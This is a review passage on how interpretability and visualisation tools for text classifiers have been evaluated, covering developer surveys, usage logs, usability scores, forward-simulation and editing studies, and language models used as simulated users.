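Before designing DeepNLPVis, Li and colleagues interviewed five developers and used their answers to write a questionnaire. They sent it to students in three university research groups and to developers at a large technology company, and received 38 complete replies out of 46. About two thirds of these respondents had at most three years' experience in language processing.

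| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the training loss to understand or debug a model | 89.5% | 34 |
| Logs intermediate results | 84.2% | 32 |
| Uses a tool made for understanding models | 34.2% | 13 |
| Finds it hard to spot problems in the training data with current tools | 78.9% | 30 |
| Finds it hard to see why a model mislabels certain texts | 50.0% | 19 |
| Rates the model's behaviour from layer to layer as important or very important | 63.2% | 24 |

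Li and colleagues count both TensorBoard and BertViz as tools for understanding models. Many developers use TensorBoard only to plot training curves, so fewer than 13 people may have looked at activations or weights.

Respondents were less interested in views that showed more of the model's internals. More than 80% wanted to see the model's overall behaviour on the training data, and more than 70% wanted help finding important texts and words. Few asked for views of neurons, but the questionnaire grouped neurons with activation functions, recurrent cells and convolution layers in one item, so the low rating may not reflect opinions about neurons alone. The replies also predate sparse-feature tools such as SAEfarer.

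The figure of 63.2% comes from only 38 replies, so the true share could be between about 47% and 77%, even if the respondents were a random sample. It is also easy to call a hypothetical view important. The complaint about training data is more convincing because developers already had that problem. It also fits problems found with the tools, such as the misleading word "dvd" in DeepNLPVis and the shortage of negative reviews in RNNVis.

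### Visitors and users of LSTMVis

Strobelt and colleagues put LSTMVis online in June 2016, before publishing their paper, and logged how people used the website. About 5,600 people visited in the first week, and the site had recorded about 19,500 page views after 300 days. Only 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those who did opened the datasets from the introductory video and explored no further.

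The logs overstate interest because one person can view many pages, but they also leave out anyone who installed the tool to study their own model. About 400 programmers had marked the project as a favourite on the code-sharing site GitHub and more than 95 had copied the code to change it, but these figures do not measure how many people went on to use the tool.

In a few documented cases, researchers outside the team have used LSTMVis, applying it to business processes, vague language in website privacy policies, and genomics. The genomics researcher contacted the team after the release and used the tool on a network that processes DNA. He noticed that one layer used very few of its units and that another had errors from a badly aligned convolutional layer. This is better evidence than the page views, because an outside user found faults in his own model. Strobelt and colleagues report that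 the findings helped him plan later experiments, but they don't say whether the network improved.

### Learning to operate a tool

After the DeepNLPVis case studies, Li and colleagues spent 50 to 70 minutes interviewing each of the five experts who had worked with them. The experts needed 25.5 minutes on average to become familiar with the tool and thought the effort worthwhile. They said they had to check texts one at a time in TensorBoard, whereas DeepNLPVis led them from the dataset to a suspicious word and then to a sentence. They also expected it to help them explain models to colleagues in product teams, but the researchers did not test this.

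Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer on five PhD students who studied interpretability and already knew about sparse autoencoders. Each session took two hours. After a tutorial and practice questions, the students had 30 minutes to explore the AG News classifier in any way they liked. They then filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with ten statements rated from 1 to 5. Its odd-numbered statements are positive and its even-numbered ones negative, so the score is

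2.5 × [(sum of odd ratings − 5) + (25 − sum of even ratings)]

The five students' scores were 90, 70, 80, 80 and 75, which average 79, or "good" on a common verbal scale. For comparison, someone who rates every positive statement 4 and every negative one 2 gets a score of 75. With so few people, the average for similar users could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 88. The questionnaire asks about things like ease of use and confidence, so a high score doesn't show that the students understood the classifier.

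The students' requests are more informative than their scores. Some students found features with high error rates but could not tell from the short snippets whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong, so they asked for the full articles. Most students also wanted to see every feature that was active on one text. A developer with a misclassified article needs this view, but SAEfarer starts from a feature and lists texts. Three students wanted to search for features by the words that activate them.

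Some students doubted the features themselves, because they couldn't interpret them or reproduce their behaviour with new text. One student liked the tool but thought the quality of the autoencoder would limit it, which a better interface would not solve. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that students exploring an unfamiliar model for half an hour may behave differently from professionals working on their own models for weeks.

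### Predicting the classifier's label

One way to test understanding is to ask people what label the classifier will give to a new text. Researchers call this forward simulation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out a careful version with four stages:

1. The participant studies 16 texts with the classifier's labels.
2. The participant predicts the labels of new texts.
3. The participant studies the same 16 texts again, now with explanations.
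4. The participant predicts the labels from the second stage again.

Participants see the new texts without explanations, because an explanation could give away the answer. Half of the classifier's labels are wrong, so a participant who gives the correct label for every text scores only 50%. In a second kind of test, participants see an explanation for one text and predict how the classifier will label it after an edit.

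Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from trained undergraduates, using a recurrent classifier of film reviews and a second model for tables of personal data. They compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME and Anchor, a method that finds a few words whose presence almost guarantees the label. Before seeing explanations, participants predicted about 63% of the film-review labels correctly. Afterwards, their average accuracy fell by as much as 1.9 percentage points or rose by as much as 3.8, depending on the method, but none of these changes was statistically significant. LIME improved accuracy on the tables by 11 points.

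In one failure, Anchor explained a positive label with the single word "bittersweet", a rule that did not indicate what the model would do without that word. The edited text replaced it with "teary", and only 7 of 13 responses across all the methods correctly predicted that the label would become negative.

Explanations of text may still be useful despite this result. For LIME, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 10.6, so a substantial benefit is possible. Some participants also said that by the time of the test they couldn't remember what they had learned, whereas a developer with an interactive tool could look at the explanations again. But higher ratings for an explanation did not reliably go with correct predictions, which is a reason for caution about judging explanations by users' ratings.

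Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, found a sharper conflict between ratings and results. They ran the same four stages with 36 students and three classifiers that distinguish human writing from language-model text. SHAP, the third method in their comparison, scores words by their average effect across different combinations of words.

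| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rating for understanding the decision (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |

Participants liked LIME best, but it was the only method that made their predictions significantly worse. One possible reason is that its scores were misleading. In a separate test on texts that mixed human-written and machine-generated sentences, LIME's top word came from the expected kind of sentence no more often than a random word did. Another possible reason is that LIME showed only ten words, while SHAP scored every word. No group repeated the test without explanations, so the study can compare the methods but can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice.

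### Changing the classifier's mind

Interactive tools let people edit a text and see the result, which a prediction test alone does not allow. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) added editing to the test. Its 173 crowdworkers used classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, compared with 89.8% for the BERT classifier, so the crowdworkers couldn't rely on their own sense of what makes a review fake.

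For each review, the participant guessed the classifier's label and then had three minutes to lower its confidence without changing the reviewer's opinion of the hotel. The confidence and the highlights updated after each edit. Placing a test review without highlights after every two practice reviews reduced the burden on memory. Each participant saw 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews.

Besides LIME and integrated gradients, the researchers tried a linear model they had trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other reviews. One group saw highlights based on the linear model's weights. Another group also saw the 20 words the linear model linked most strongly to each class.

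| Help in the practice rounds | Labels guessed correctly | Labels changed by editing, practice | Labels changed by editing, test | Average drop in confidence, test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Linear model's highlights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Linear model's highlights and word lists | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

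None of the explanations significantly improved the guesses. Integrated gradients helped people edit while the highlights were visible, but the advantage almost disappeared in the test. Only the linear model's word lists gave a clear lasting benefit. Arora and colleagues also report that the linear model's highlights alone helped in the test, but the extra reduction in confidence was 5.0 points with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 10.7, so it may be zero.

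People using LIME followed its highlights, so inattention does not explain its weak results. They made 67% of their first word replacements in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20% expected from random editing. However, these edits lowered the classifier's confidence less than edits guided by integrated gradients or the linear model.

The accuracy figures for guessing combine all 30 reviews, including those that participants saw before they had learned anything, so they could hide an improvement towards the end. The word lists may have succeeded because a person can insert a listed word without understanding how the classifier uses it. But the lists drew on thousands of reviews, while each highlight described only one. This is a reason to prefer tools that collect a word's effects across a dataset, as DeepNLPVis does, over tools that only highlight words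 in one text at a time.

### How much there is to gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a reason why some tasks show no benefit. People can gain from an explanation only if they are not already using the information in the text:

room for improvement = (best score possible from the texts) − (best score possible from people's unaided answers)

If these scores were 90% and 87%, for example, a study would have only about 3 points to find, however good the explanation.

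A reanalysis covered two earlier experiments in which people judged texts themselves with a classifier's help. In sentiment classification, explanations added little to people's own judgement, changing their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. People were bad at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own, and highlights from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 points.

But random highlights raised it by 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 10 that overlaps the one for LIME. Much of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted. Comparing LIME only with plain text would not have shown this. Perhaps any highlights make people read more closely or accept the classifier's label more often.

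Helping people make better decisions about a text is also a different goal from helping them understand a classifier. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. This is a reason to be cautious about showing highlights to end users, but it is weaker evidence about whether explanations help developers find faults.

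### Language models as test users

These trials mostly tested word scores, rules and example texts, not displays of hidden features. Comparing many kinds of features with human participants would be expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model descriptions of a classifier's hidden features and asked it to predict the classifier's labels. They ran 24,560 combinations of settings for about $7. They present this as a way to choose which human studies are worth funding, not as a replacement for them.

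Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that the simulated users could often ignore the explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's design, half of the classifier's labels were wrong. A language model given only a task description and the class names still predicted more than 70% of the labels on several datasets. Even if it matched every correct label, it had to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors to score 70%, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. This is possible if both models find the same texts confusing.

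Adding explanations, including sparse features, usually improved the score only slightly. For a classifier of professions, an ordinary sparse autoencoder linked dentists to words such as "teeth", while another method's main feature for dentists was about professors and counted against the class. Both methods averaged 0.712 across three medical professions. The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the labels were harder for the language model to guess.

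Replacing the class names with codes such as "Class_1" prevents this kind of guessing, but a high score may then mean only that the features revealed the names of the classes. When Poché and colleagues added a fake explanation that just named the class behind each code, it beat every real method.

Guo and colleagues tested a language model rather than people, so their result is limited evidence about human users. They asked the model to judge, from a list of sparse features, whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the judge's accuracy rose by only 2 points with three features and 4 points with five. A short list can therefore be informative but hard to use, at least for this judge. Agreement on labels doesn't show whether a tool helps people either. DECODE's experts gave similar overall counts of well-explained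 features, but nobody asked them to predict a model's output.

### Case studies and comparative trials

Most evidence that visual tools improve classifiers comes from case studies with people close to the project. Li and colleagues chose the two experts in the DeepNLPVis case studies from the five who had helped set the tool's requirements, and later interviewed all five about its usability. In the RNNVis case study, the expert was a co-author. These experts know what the tool can do and have reason to persist with it. The case studies show that a tool can reveal a fault, but they don't show how often an ordinary user would find it or whether a spreadsheet of errors would have worked as well.

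FIND's repairs are stronger evidence because outside crowdworkers judged the filters, although the repairs widened the gender gap on one dataset. But the experiment tested decisions based on word clouds, not developers working freely with a complete tool.

Sharma and Rawassizadeh compared NeuroViz with other tools by asking 31 graduate students to explore seven visualisation tools for five to seven minutes each, in random order. The students then rated usability, mental workload and trust. Having the same students rate every tool reduces the effect of generous or harsh raters, and the random order spreads out the effects of practice and fatigue.

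NeuroViz had an average usability score of 80.97, against 77.82 for TensorFlow Playground, but the difference was not statistically significant. It scored significantly higher than most of the other tools, and the paper understates its advantage by correcting twice for multiple comparisons. With six comparisons, researchers can either multiply each *p*-value by six and compare it with 0.05, or leave it unchanged and compare it with 0.05/6 = 0.0083. Sharma and Rawassizadeh did both. With a single correction, NeuroViz scored significantly higher on usability than five of the six tools, instead of four. It also had a significantly lower workload than the same five, where the paper reports no significant differences.

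The comparison is still not entirely fair, because Netron, which had the lowest usability score, displays the structure of a finished model and has no training to animate. The paper also says in one place that each student used all seven tools in one session, and in another that two of the tools belonged to a separate phase. Of the 26 students who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools made neural networks seem more transparent. Nobody tested whether the students could predict a network's behaviour or find a fault. NeuroViz also handles only small networks for tables of numbers.

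A trial could give two groups of developers the same text classifier with a known, planted shortcut, like those Bastings and colleagues used to test word scores. One group would have linked views of words, units and weights, and the other only a confusion matrix and a list of errors. The researchers would count how many people in each group found the shortcut, then test their repaired classifiers on new texts. If 80% of the first group and 50% of the second found it, the trial would need about 39 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
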